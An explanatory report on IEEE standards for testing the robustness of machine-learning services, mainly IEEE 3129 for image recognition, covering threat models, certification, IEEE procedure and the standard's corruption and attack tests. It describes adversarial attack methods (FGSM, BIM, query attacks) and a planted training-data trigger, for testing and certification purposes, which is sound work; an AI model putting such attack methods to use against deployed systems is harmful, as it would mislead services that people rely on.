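# IEEE standards for robust machine learning and how certification to them would work

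## What do "robust" and "certified" mean for a machine-learning system?

Machine learning is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Robustness is the ability of such a system to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs are degraded or deliberately manipulated. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body for engineers, publishes technical standards through its Standards Association (IEEE SA). Two of its recent standards cover the testing of machine-learning services, IEEE 3129-2023 for image recognition and IEEE 3168-2024 for language processing. IEEE also runs a certification programme for AI, CertifAIEd, but its criteria are ethical and do not include resistance to attack. Both "robust" and "certified" have more than one meaning in the literature, so a claim that is true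 in one sense can be false in another.

### Two ways an image classifier fails

An image classifier in a car receives a camera picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "speed limit" or "pedestrian". The picture is a list of numbers, with one brightness value from 0 to 255 for each colour of each pixel. The classifier might label a stop sign correctly on a clear day but return "speed limit" when fog on the lens lowers the contrast. The fog is a corruption, meaning a degradation of the input that isn't intended to cause an error. Noise, blur and image compression are other corruptions.

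The same error can occur with a clean lens if someone shifts many of the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing each shift so that the label changes. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni et al., 2026), a survey of twenty years of such work, traces it back to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that slight edits to a message could carry it past a spam filter. Image classifiers became the main subject after 2014. The alteration can also be physical. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists known cases that include stop signs that classifiers labelled as speed limit signs and people whom recognition systems misidentified because of the glasses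 they wore.

Good test results in fog are weak evidence that a system will withstand attacks, because fog does not target the system's weaknesses. A tester can simulate fog at several densities, count the errors, and expect a similar count in similar fog. An attacker looks for the particular input that fails, and can keep looking after the test is over. Much of the research literature separates attacks from natural conditions by definition. Tekeste and colleagues use "robustness" only for inputs that an adversary has perturbed and place natural noise out of scope. Vassilev and colleagues likewise use it for withstanding attacks on security and privacy. A supplier can therefore be right to call a product robust after a fog test even if a researcher is right to call it fragile after an attack.

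### What the attacker may do

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything. If the attacker replaces the whole picture with a photograph of a speed limit sign, even a perfect classifier will answer "speed limit". A meaningful test therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have.

An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from full access to its internals, in a white-box attack, to only being able to submit inputs and read outputs, in a black-box attack. A white-box attacker can use the numerical weights that training produced to calculate, for every pixel, whether a higher or lower value would push the model towards a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method, an early white-box attack, makes that calculation once and then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. A black-box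 attacker has to find a harmful change by trial and error, so the number of queries becomes part of the attacker's budget, along with computing power. A threat model that covers only inputs leaves out some attackers, such as one who tampers with the training data.

Tests and proofs of robustness usually limit the size of the change an attacker may make. This limit is called the perturbation bound, and researchers measure it with a distance from a family known as Lp norms, two of which are common. Suppose a picture has only three pixels, with values (100, 150, 200), and an attacker changes them to (103, 146, 200). The differences are 3, −4 and 0.

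- The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign: max(3, 4, 0) = 4.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 4² + 0²) = √25 = 5.

The two distances can rank the same changes differently. In a three-pixel picture, raising one pixel by 5 gives a distance of 5 under both. Raising all three pixels by 4 gives an L-infinity distance of 4 but an L2 distance of √48, about 6.9. An L-infinity bound of 4 therefore permits the change to all three pixels but not the change to one, while an L2 bound of 5 does the opposite. The gap grows with the size of the picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and shifting each by 4 still gives an L-infinity distance of 4 but an L2 distance of about 1,552. A claim of robustness "up to 4" has no definite meaning until the claimant names the distance and the scale of the pixel values,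 which many researchers divide by 255 before they start.

Neither distance describes fog well, or patterned glasses, which change some pixels a great deal. Tekeste and colleagues list physical transformations as a type of permitted change alongside small, bounded ones. The distances suit text even less, because a word cannot change by a small numerical amount, so attackers on language systems paraphrase or edit the text instead.

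The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system still handles correctly after a stated corruption or attack. Suppose the car's classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly, 780 of the same pictures in simulated fog, and 310 after a white-box attack with an L-infinity bound of 4. Its ordinary accuracy is 95%, but it has no single robust accuracy, because the figure is 78% in the fog test and 31% under the attack. The 31% is an upper limit for that bound, since a stronger attack might cause errors on some of the remaining 310 pictures. Tekeste and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report ordinary and robust accuracy side by side, under equal budgets, and disclose the limits on queries and computation.

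### Two meanings of "certified"

Besides robust accuracy, Tekeste and colleagues name another way to measure robustness: "formal certification guarantees". Certification in that phrase is a piece of mathematics. Take a classifier *f*, one particular input *x* and a radius *r*. The researcher proves that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* whose distance from *x* is at most *r*.

Such a proof covers every picture within the radius, including those produced by attacks not yet invented, which no finite set of tests can do. "Robustness guarantee" is a less confusing name for it. The proof applies only to one model and to pictures close to one input, so a picture taken a metre further along the road needs its own proof. It also does not show that the original label was right. If the model labels a stop sign "speed limit", there can still be a valid proof that no small change will alter that label.

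In industry, certification comes from an institution. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the current international definition, "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment", with accreditation excepted. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the object meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, defines a third party as independent of the object's provider and having no interest in the object as a user. A manufacturer's own statement is therefore a declaration, not a certification, however good the tests behind it. According to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, the assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

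Either type can exist without the other. A university group can prove guarantees for a model that no outside body has examined, and a certification body can certify a product based on tests alone. A proof could serve as evidence for a certificate, but only if the requirements called for one. A buyer who reads "certified robust" in a research paper may mistakenly think that an independent body has approved the product.

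### From a requirement to a mark

Conformity assessment means checking a claim that something meets a standard, through testing, inspection, auditing and certification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), NIST's introduction to the subject, describes these activities as separate but closely interrelated, so if any one is missing or done poorly, the others can provide less confidence. The table applies the main links to the sign classifier, using invented figures.

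| Link | What it settles | For the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the product has to do | Recognise road signs in fog |
| Test method | How to measure it | Add simulated fog at three densities to 1,000 pictures and count the correct labels |
| Pass mark | Which result is good enough | At least 90% correct at the middle density |
| Competent laboratory | Who may measure | A laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025 |
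| Certification body | Who decides and issues the certificate | An independent body that meets ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Mark | How buyers learn of the decision | A logo, and an entry in a public register |
| Surveillance | Whether the decision still holds | New tests every year and after each retraining |

An accreditation body checks the competence of the laboratory and the certification body, and itself follows a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. A scheme owner writes the rules for how the parts fit together. The organisations that publish the standards often take no part in testing, certification or accreditation. According to *Conformity assessment*, an ISO web page for the general public, ISO does not certify anything itself, and an applicant has to find an outside certification body.

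Surveillance is especially important for machine learning. Carnahan and Phelps describe it as repeating assessment activities so that the original statement remains valid, for example by taking certified products from the market and testing them again. For a pipe or a plug, the concern is that production quality will decline. A developer who retrains a model, however, has replaced the object that the laboratory tested, even if the product keeps its name.

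Many standards contain both a test method and a requirement, which makes the two easy to confuse. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a performance standard for water pipes, which might set the pressure a pipe must withstand and a method for testing whether a sample does so. Without the required pressure, laboratories could still measure the pressure at which each pipe bursts and compare the results, but no pipe could fail the standard. Similarly, a standard that specifies how to add fog and count the classifier's errors allows a fair comparison of two products, but it gives no basis for calling either one robust until someone sets a pass mark.

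Testing alone also does not amount to approval. It determines a characteristic of an object by following a procedure and, as Carnahan and Phelps point out, does not include an attestation. The laboratory may even belong to the manufacturer. A certificate records a decision that someone has made based on evidence such as a test report.

IEEE has experience with the whole sequence in other fields. Its Conformity Assessment Program develops test plans, authorises laboratories, issues certificates, licenses a logo and keeps a register of certified products (IEEE SA, *IEEE Conformity Assessment Program (ICAP)*). It goes beyond a published standard because the standard's implementation is "often open to interpretation", according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Conformity Assessment Program (ICAP) FAQs*. One such programme covers phasor measurement units, which take time-synchronised readings of current and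 voltage across a power grid. It has a standard for the devices, a separate test specification, an authorised laboratory at the utility Consumers Energy in Michigan, and a public register (IEEE, 2021).

Manufacturers had been selling such devices for years, backed only by their own claims. In Compliance Magazine's *Why standards-based conformity assessment is critical and how companies can get involved*, a trade article that argues for certification, reports that NIST tested a range of them in 2014 and found that 80% did not comply with the IEEE standard. Many of the manufacturers then changed their products and passed, and IEEE revised the standard to remove ambiguities and adjust some performance limits. NIST could identify these failures only because the standard set limits to test against. Slides from IEEE SA (2014) allow nine months to two years to develop a standard, another six months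 to a year for the test specification, and at least six months more for the certification programme.

### What an IEEE document can require

People often call anything that IEEE publishes in this line a "standard", but the documents differ in force. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* distinguishes these types:

- A **standard** contains mandatory requirements.
- A **recommended practice** presents procedures and positions that IEEE prefers.
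- A **guide** suggests alternative approaches to good practice without a clear-cut recommendation.
- A **trial-use** document can be any of these, and stays in effect for at most three years.

The title normally shows the type, since it begins with "Standard for", "Recommended Practice for" or "Guide for". Unfinished projects have a P before their number, and IEEE forbids using their drafts to claim conformance.

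IEEE SA's *Operations Manual* defines the verbs used in its standards documents. "Shall" marks a requirement that users must follow without deviation to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that one option is particularly suitable or that a course of action is preferred but not required. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. Conformance depends only on the normative text, which is chiefly the main clauses and any annexes labeled normative. The introduction, notes and informative annexes don't count toward conformance, so a robustness threshold in an informative annex would not be binding.

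What conformity means also depends on whom a "shall" binds, and a standard could contain requirements for the tester, the supplier or both. For example, a standard might say, "The tester shall apply noise at five levels." A tester who does so has conformed, and so does the test report, even if it records a robust accuracy of 12%. A very fragile product could then truthfully be described as "tested in accordance with the standard." The requirement "The service shall classify at least 90% of the noisy pictures correctly" instead binds the supplier, and a service can fail it.

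IEEE's drafting rules do not forbid the stricter sentence. IEEE SA's (2021) style manual lists test methods and performance requirements as permitted content, and a standard may include technical criteria for judging conformity, although it may not prescribe a particular laboratory or certification body. However, the manual advises drafters to avoid guarantees that unforeseen circumstances could upset and, for example, to replace "to prevent" with "to reduce". This advice is sensible for robustness, which depends on the ingenuity of future attackers, and it limits what anyone could claim for a conforming product.

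### The position in 2021

Before IEEE published its two test standards, certification bodies had little guidance on machine learning. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 research papers from January 2015 to September 2020 in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*. They used "certification" in the institutional sense of a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements, and concluded that no such certification method yet existed for machine-learning software. They also found no published standard specifically for certifying this software.

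Tambon and colleagues start with how engineers certify ordinary software. DO-178C, the main document for airborne systems, includes a criterion that requires developers to test all the conditions that contribute to a decision in the program, which assumes that somebody wrote those conditions down. A trained model gets its rules from data, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code, and most of the older standards no longer fit. ISO/PAS 21448, a newer standard for road vehicles, addressed hazards that arise without any fault in the program, but Tambon and colleagues found no strict criteria in it for adversarial examples or for inputs unlike the training data. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published seven documents by the time of the review and was preparing 22 more. The ones the review discusses, including a technical report on robustness,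 gave overviews rather than detailed specifications.

The finding rests on narrower evidence than the review's title suggests. The review's search terms focused on cars and aircraft, and it excluded security threats on the grounds that they affect all software. The finding is therefore more about certifying transport safety than about deliberate attackers. The review also predates both IEEE 3129 and IEEE 3168.

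## What has IEEE published on robustness, and who wrote it?

IEEE began work on IEEE 3129-2023, a robustness test for image recognition, in 2021, the year Tambon and colleagues found no published standard for certifying machine-learning software. The IEEE SA Standards Board authorised the project on 9 November 2021 and approved the text on 15 February 2023, and IEEE published it on 2 June 2023 (IEEE, 2023). The working group that wrote it also produced IEEE 3168-2024, for language services.

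### How an IEEE standard comes about

Each standard starts with a project authorisation request (PAR), in which a standing committee proposes the work. For IEEE 3129, this was the IEEE Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee. The New Standards Committee (NesCom) reviews the request, and the Standards Board decides on it. According to IEEE's *Standards Board Bylaws*, an authorisation lasts four years. The committee can ask for an extension of one or more years. If it doesn't ask before the deadline, IEEE may withdraw the project.

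A working group then writes the draft, and IEEE organises the group by one of two methods. Under the individual method, people take part based on their own qualifications and experience. Under the entity method, which IEEE used for 3129, the members are organisations such as companies, government agencies and universities. Each sends a representative, who may act on the organisation's instructions. Only Entity Members of IEEE SA can vote in such a group. Others may observe the meetings, and speak if the chair allows it, but do not receive the drafts. An entity project needs only three voting members in good standing to remain valid.

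The vote on the finished draft takes place in a separate balloting group. IEEE SA invites everyone who has registered an interest and keeps the invitation open for at least 15 days. An entity ballot needs at least five organisations, and each has one vote. Every voter declares an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. In its current operations manual, IEEE SA sets three thresholds:

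- At least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot.
- Abstentions must stay below 30% of the returned ballots.
- At least 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour. A vote against counts here only if the voter explains it with comments.

IEEE 3129 had sixteen organisations in its balloting group. Under these thresholds, a group of that size could approve a draft with seven votes. Twelve organisations would have to return a ballot, and three of them could abstain. Seven votes in favour and two reasoned objections from the other nine would give 78% approval. This is an extreme case, and the published standard lists the voters but not their votes, so the real margin may have been much wider.

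The working group, or a subgroup of it, must answer each comment and make a reasonable attempt to satisfy the objectors, but it may reject a proposed change if it gives its reasons. Substantive changes and unresolved objections that came with comments go back to the voters for at least ten more days. A public review runs for 60 days from the opening of the ballot. Anyone may buy the draft and comment on it during the review without getting a vote, and the working group must reply.

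The draft then goes to RevCom, the Standards Board's review committee, and to the Board itself, where at least 75% of the voting members present must approve it. The Board rules on the procedure, so approval means that the ballot showed consensus and that the committee considered the remaining objections. IEEE hears appeals about procedure but not about technical decisions, which stay with the standards committee and the groups below it.

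In the front matter of 3129, IEEE (2023) undertakes to review every standard at least every ten years, and cautions that a text older than that without a revision probably no longer reflects the state of the art. IEEE moves a standard to inactive status if nobody has revised it within ten years, a limit that falls in 2033 for 3129. A committee may revise a standard sooner, and IEEE encourages review in its bylaws whenever new information appears. Researchers publish new attacks on image classifiers every year, so a tester could go on using the 2023 text long after better attacks exist.

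### The documents that bear on robustness

In October 2026, the AI Standards Committee listed 28 published documents. Only two, 3129 and 3168, have titles that mention robustness, but several others cover related problems. The table combines the committee's list with short descriptions from IEEE's online AI portfolio, and adds two unfinished projects.

| Number | Year | Type | Status | What it covers |
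|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3129 | 2023 | Standard | Active | Testing image-recognition services under corruptions and adversarial attacks |
| IEEE 3168 | 2024 | Standard | Active | Testing language-processing services under corruptions and adversarial attacks |
| IEEE 2841 | 2022 | Recommended practice | Published | Evaluating and improving the reliability of deep-learning algorithms |
| IEEE 3378 | 2025 | Standard | Published | A framework and process for evaluating large-scale deep-learning models |
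| IEEE 2945 | 2023 | Standard | Published | Functional, performance and security requirements for face-recognition systems |
| IEEE 2986 | 2023 | Recommended practice | Published | Privacy and security in federated machine learning |
| IEEE 3350 | 2025 | Recommended practice | Published | Improving how well medical-imaging AI generalises |
| P3157 | PAR 2022 | Recommended practice | Project, not yet published | Vulnerability tests for computer-vision models |
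| P2975.2 | No date on the portfolio page | Standard | Project in January 2026 | Verification and validation of deep-learning models in manufacturing |

IEEE 2841 and IEEE 3378 concern the evaluation of deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The public summary of IEEE 2841 describes recommendations for measuring and improving an algorithm's reliability, to shorten development and raise software quality. IEEE 2841 is only a recommended practice, but IEEE 3378 is a full standard and applies a similar "framework and process" to large-scale models. Neither the summary of 2841 nor the title of 3378 mentions attacks, so a buyer should not take conformity with either one as evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

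The other published documents each address one part of the problem. IEEE 2986 covers federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays with its separate owners, so a dishonest participant can interfere with the training. Its portfolio entry mentions examples of such attacks, as well as defences against unintended failures. IEEE 3350 covers generalisation, which means performing well on data that differs from the training data. A model trained on scans from one hospital may do worse on scans from another, even if no one has degraded or altered the images. IEEE 2945 sets requirements for face recognition as an application, and its public description includes security but does not mention adversarial examples.

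P2975.2 would address the product more directly. According to the portfolio, it covers requirements and constraints that industrial deep-learning models must satisfy. Its status is less certain than that of the other entries. A January 2026 copy of the portfolio page still listed it as a project, but the same copy showed P3110, P3127 and P3128 as unfinished, although the committee's list dates all three to 2025. P2975.2 is not among the withdrawal or extension requests in IEEE's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026). The public record therefore shows at most that the project existed at the start of the year and that its committee had not asked in September to extend or drop it.

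The committee has recently moved towards other subjects. It published 15 of its 28 documents in 2025 and 2026, on topics such as fairness, compilers, dialogue systems and the management of large language models. The September agenda lists eight new projects for the committee. Most apply AI to a particular industry, such as solar power, agriculture or rail equipment, and none has robustness in its title.

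### P3157 and the question of when to stop testing

P3157 is the project most likely to add to the two robustness standards. IEEE authorised it on 24 March 2022, about four and a half months after 3129 (IEEE, 2022). It is still unpublished after four and a half years, whereas the working group for 3129 had an approved text after about fifteen months.

According to the project page for IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models for Computer Vision*, the document is to cover four areas:

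- definitions of vulnerabilities in machine-learning models and in the processes that train them
- ways to select and apply the means of testing
- ways to decide when a test is complete and when to end it
- metrics for vulnerabilities and for the completeness of a test

Including training would widen the threat model. A tester who only submits altered pictures to a finished classifier may miss a weakness that someone planted in its training data, such as a sticker pattern that makes the model return "speed limit" for any sign that carries it. The classifier works normally until a picture contains the pattern, which random noise is very unlikely to produce.

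The rules for completeness address the risk that a search for failures will stop too early. Suppose two laboratories test the same road-sign classifier. One tries 1,000 altered pictures, finds no error and stops. The other finds its first error on attempt 40,000. Both reports are accurate, but a buyer who saw only the first would think the product much safer. A trained model has no written decision conditions for a tester to check one by one, so someone has to choose another measure of coverage, or fix the number of attempts, before the test begins. If P3157 supplied a usable rule, laboratories could compare results fairly, and a certification body could refuse a test that ended too early. Meeting the rule would not show that the model had no further weaknesses, because a completeness metric covers only the kinds of input it counts.

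A recommended practice would not oblige anyone to follow such a rule. A certification scheme could make the rule binding by including it in its requirements, as many schemes do with outside documents.

As of early October 2026, no public record shows that IEEE has published or extended P3157. The project page still showed an active authorisation in June, the document is absent from the committee's October list of published standards, and the September agenda contains no request to extend or withdraw it. The authorisation probably expires at the end of 2026. IEEE (2025) gave the projects it authorised in December 2025 until December 2029, and every extension it granted at that meeting runs to the end of a December. By the same convention, a project authorised in 2022 would last until December 2026. P3157's active status in June supports this reading, since a strict four-year term would have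 ended in March.

The next decision is close, as IEEE's 2026 calendar gives 19 October as the deadline for submissions to the December meetings, and the Standards Board meets from 7 to 9 December. The committee could ask for more time or, if the ballot is over, submit the finished text. If it does neither, IEEE may remove the project administratively, and IEEE's *09-Dec-2025 NesCom Agenda* (2025) has a standing item for such removals. A project can still be published after an extension. IEEE's *22 Oct 2025 NesCom recommendations* (2025) include extending P2863, the same committee's project on how organisations govern AI, until the end of 2026, and IEEE has since published it.

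### The organisations behind IEEE 3129

The published standard names the members of its working group, which Qing An chaired. IEEE lists twelve organisations. The six companies are Alibaba, Alipay, RealAI, Changan Automobile, Cloudwalk and Microsoft, which is the only member from outside China. The six academic members are Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Xi'an Jiaotong University, Zhejiang University, Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

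Sixteen organisations made up the balloting group, which did not include Microsoft. Six had also belonged to the working group: Alibaba, Changan, Cloudwalk, Huazhong, Xi'an Jiaotong and the Tsinghua school. The other ten included Huawei, Lenovo, China Telecommunications, the steelmaker Ansteel and the face-recognition company YITU. Fourteen of the sixteen are Chinese, and the standard gives no country for the other two, 0xSenses Corporation and 1stCycle Corporation.

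A narrow group can skew a test method without meaning to. Its members decide which corruptions and attacks to include, how severe to make them, and which errors matter. They are likely to start from the services they know. A company that sells image recognition also has a commercial interest in a test that its own products can pass. The lists include no government regulator and none of the large international certification bodies, although they would have to work with the method if a certificate ever relied on it.

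IEEE's rules address part of this worry. Meetings are open to all interested parties, and any organisation could have joined the ballot by paying the fee or commented during the public review. IEEE also limits the size of each interest category. In a group of sixteen, no category may have more than five members, so the voters must fall into at least four categories and producers alone could not have carried the vote. The lists in the standard do not show who belonged to which category, but IEEE SA supplies that information on request once a standard is approved. The standards committee must also watch for dominance, which the bylaws define partly as influence that prevents fair consideration of other views. If the Standards Board finds dominance in an entity project, the default remedy is to merge the dominating organisations' votes into one.

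These safeguards restrict interest categories and the influence of particular organisations, but not the number of voters from one country, so a ballot in which nearly every voter is Chinese can fully satisfy them. Outsiders have a right to take part, but membership and staff time cost money, and a European laboratory with no customer asking for a robustness test in 2022 had little reason to pay for them.

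The participant lists are weak evidence about the quality of the method. Half the working group came from universities and research institutes, and a person's nationality does not affect whether their way of adding noise to a picture is sound. The lists are more useful as evidence about acceptance. A regulator or buyer in a country not represented on the lists cannot assume that laboratories, competitors or customers in their own market have examined the text and agreed to it. They would have to judge the method on its merits or wait until others had used it.

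In the notices at the front of 3129, IEEE says that volunteers write its standards and that it administers the process but "does not independently evaluate, test, or verify" the accuracy of the information or the soundness of the judgments in them. It supplies the text "as is", does not warrant that it is fit for a particular purpose, and says that its standards do not guarantee safety or security. Complying with a standard does not amount to complying with the law. The same notices appear in every IEEE standard, so they are not a sign of special doubt about robustness testing. But they mean that the IEEE name is not evidence that anyone has checked whether a good score under 3129 predicts good behaviour in use.

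IEEE also declines to interpret its standards. If two laboratories read a clause of 3129 differently and reach different scores, neither can ask IEEE for a ruling. They can propose a change of wording, but the committee would need a new authorisation to revise or amend the standard. In August 2026 the working group had no active project.

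## How does the IEEE test for image recognition work?

IEEE 3129, *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation* (2023), is a procedure for testing a finished image-recognition service from the outside. The tester collects clean pictures with known labels, makes degraded or manipulated copies, sends both to the service, and counts the correct answers. The procedure covers services that label a whole picture, draw a box around each object, or assign every pixel to a class.

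### Testing through the interface

The service usually runs in the cloud, and customers' software sends it pictures and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The tester uses the same API and gets the same answers as a customer, so every test under 3129 is black-box. IEEE notes in the introduction that developers also need white-box tests while they build a model, but gives no method for them.

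An outside laboratory can test this way without the company's model weights. The test also covers the whole service, including any resizing or compression of the picture before it reaches the model, which could weaken an attack. But without the weights, the tester cannot directly calculate the most harmful change to the picture, so a good score is weak evidence about an attacker who has a copy of them.

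The tester still needs some help from the provider. Clause 4.7.6.1 requires the tester to find out from the provider which label sets the service uses and to use the same sets to label the test pictures. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested four commercial services (Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud) without such help. They had to read each service's answers to clean pictures and decide by hand which labels matched their own. One of the researchers, Shouling Ji, later represented Zhejiang University in the working group for 3129.

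### Who runs the test

Clause 4.5 defines three roles. The test requester asks for the test, the tester runs it, and the service provider supplies the service being tested. A requester may be a customer choosing between services already on sale, or a provider who wants a check before release or at intervals afterwards. The tester may be a customer with the necessary skills, the provider, or an independent laboratory.

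One company can therefore hold all three roles, which makes the test a self-evaluation under clause 4.4. In a third-party evaluation, a separate laboratory runs the test, generally with the provider's permission. IEEE expects this laboratory to be qualified and independent but lists no qualifications. The difference matters because many of the settings depend on an agreement between requester and tester, and a provider that tests its own service decides those settings alone.

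### The plan and the report

Clause 4.6 puts the work in a fixed order: plan, corruption tests, adversarial tests, report. In the plan, the requester and the tester settle:

- which service they will test and how the tester will get access to it
- which corruptions and attacks the tester will use
- where the pictures will come from
- settings that depend on the type of service, such as a confidence threshold
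- settings for each corruption or attack, such as its severity or the perturbation bound

The report must identify the service and the tester, describe the steps of each test, and give the source of the pictures, the metrics, all of these settings and the results. The tester also gives the requester anything else needed to repeat the evaluation. No one has to publish any of this.

### The corruption tests

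The tester uses an algorithm to apply each corruption to the same clean pictures, because real fog or snow is hard to control. IEEE takes most of its corruptions from a 2019 benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich and adds style transfer, which redraws a picture in another visual style.

| Family | Members | How to produce one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson, impulse | Gaussian: add a random value to every pixel |
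| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian | Zoom: mix the picture with an enlarged copy |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Fog: draw an artificial haze over the picture |
| Digital change | Brightness, contrast, geometric change, pixelation, compression | Pixelation: shrink the picture, then enlarge it again |
| Mask | Random occlusion | Cover part of the picture |
| Style transfer | Sketch, oil painting, Picasso, Mondrian | Have a neural network repaint the content |

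Each copy has only one corruption, so the test shows how well the service handles that corruption alone. But a photograph taken from a moving car in fog has both motion blur and haze, and a service might handle each separately but fail on the combination.

The severity of a corruption can affect the result as much as its type, since thin mist and dense fog both count as fog. In clause 5.2, IEEE recommends testing at different severities and lets the two parties choose the levels. Its formulas don't include severity, so one tester might report each level separately and another might average them.

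### The adversarial tests

The first type of attack in clause 4.3 is the transfer attack. The tester takes a substitute model whose weights are available, builds adversarial examples against it, and sends them to the service under test in the hope that they will fool it too. For the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the formula is:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the clean picture, *ε* is the perturbation bound, and *L* is the substitute's loss, which grows as the substitute's answer moves away from the correct label. The sign of the gradient, ∇*L*, shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss. The Basic Iteration Method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. A variant, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of the earlier ones.

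An attack's success depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used ResNet-50 as the substitute and tried the attacks on thirteen targets, with 1,000 pictures and an L-infinity bound of 16 on the 0–255 scale. BIM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the pictures but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, on only 7.5%. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% but did better than BIM on the transformer, at 11.9%. An attack that nearly always fools the substitute can therefore still fail on most pictures against the service. Mao and colleagues also found that one-step attacks worked better than iterative ones on the commercial services.

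A tester who picks an unsuitable substitute will thus overstate the service's robust accuracy. Clause 4.6 does not include the substitute among the items for the plan, but a careful tester would record it with the attack's other settings.

The second type, the query attack, needs no substitute. The tester sends a picture, studies the answer, changes the picture and tries again. In a score-based attack, the service returns its confidence in each label. Square Attack, for example, changes a small square of the picture at a random position and keeps the change if the service's confidence in the correct label falls. In a decision-based attack, the tester receives only the label. Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the service mislabels, then reduces the alteration step by step while keeping the label wrong.

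Clause 5.4 requires a maximum number of queries and requires the tester to stop as soon as the service gives a wrong answer. This suits Square Attack, which stays within the perturbation bound throughout. Boundary Attack starts with a picture that the service already gets wrong, so following the clause literally would end the test there, however much the picture had been altered. The tester therefore has to add the condition that the change is within the bound.

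The query limit is an assumption about how many queries an attacker can make. *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), gives rate limits, cost and fear of detection as reasons why an attacker may have few queries. An attacker who runs an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware may have no limit. *SoK* also shows that the ranking of attacks can change when each attack has the same information. A report should therefore state how many queries the tester made and what the service returned (a label, a few scores or all of them).

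Annex A names 28 attacks, twelve transfer and sixteen query. By method they fall roughly into these groups:

| Type | Method | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Follow the substitute's gradient | FGSM, BIM, Projected Gradient Descent, MI-FGSM, Sparse L1 Descent |
| Transfer | Solve an optimisation problem for a small change | CW (Carlini and Wagner), Decoupling Direction Norm, Elastic-net |
| Transfer | Disturb the substitute's inner layers | Dispersion Reduction, Fast Feature, Fast Adaptive Boundary (as the annex presents it) |
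| Transfer | Shift the image's geometry | Spatial Attack |
| Query | Estimate the gradient from scores | Zeroth Order Optimization, Bandit, Natural Gradient Descent, P-RGF, SignHunter |
| Query | Try changes and keep those that help | Greedy Local Search, SimBA, Square |
| Query | Follow the border between two labels | Boundary, HopSkipJump, Query Efficient Boundary-based, qFool, GeoDA, SurFree |
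| Query | Choose better directions to search | Discrete Cosine Transformation, Output Diversity Sampling |

The annex introduces both lists with "should be tested", but it is informative and so does not bind the tester. Clause 5.4, which is binding, lets the tester and the requester choose the attacks and sets no minimum number, so a test that uses none of the 28 listed attacks could still conform.

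### From answers to scores

Suppose the tester has *M* clean pictures. Let *c*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if the service answers correctly for picture *i* after attack *j*, and 0 otherwise. Clause 4.7 has four measures.

- **Accuracy** is the share of the *M* clean pictures that the service answers correctly.
- **Robustness to one attack** is *R*(*j*) = [*c*(1, *j*) + *c*(2, *j*) + … + *c*(*M*, *j*)] / *M*.
- **Average robustness** over *K* attacks is [*R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(*K*)] / *K*.
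- **Worst-case robustness** multiplies the results for each picture, *c*(*i*, 1) × *c*(*i*, 2) × … × *c*(*i*, *K*), adds up the *M* products and divides by *M*. One wrong answer makes a picture's product 0, so a picture counts only if it survives every attack tried.

The tester calculates the last three once for corruptions and once for attacks. "Worst case" refers only to the attacks in the test.

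The average and the worst case can differ widely. If a tester uses 10,000 pictures and three attacks, and the service withstands the attacks on 80%, 70% and 60% of the pictures, its average robustness is 70%. The attacks cause 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 errors, but these totals do not show how many different pictures the service gets wrong.

| Which pictures the attacks defeat | Pictures that survive all three | Worst-case robustness |
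|---|---|---|
| The same ones, as far as possible | 10,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 | 60% |
| Statistically independent sets | 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 3,360 | 33.6% |
| Different ones, as far as possible | 10,000 − 9,000 = 1,000 | 10% |

An attacker who can try all three methods on a picture needs only one to work, so the worst case is a better measure of that threat than the average. The average is also easy to inflate. Adding a fourth, weak attack that the service withstands on 90% of the pictures raises the average to 75%, but it cannot raise the worst case.

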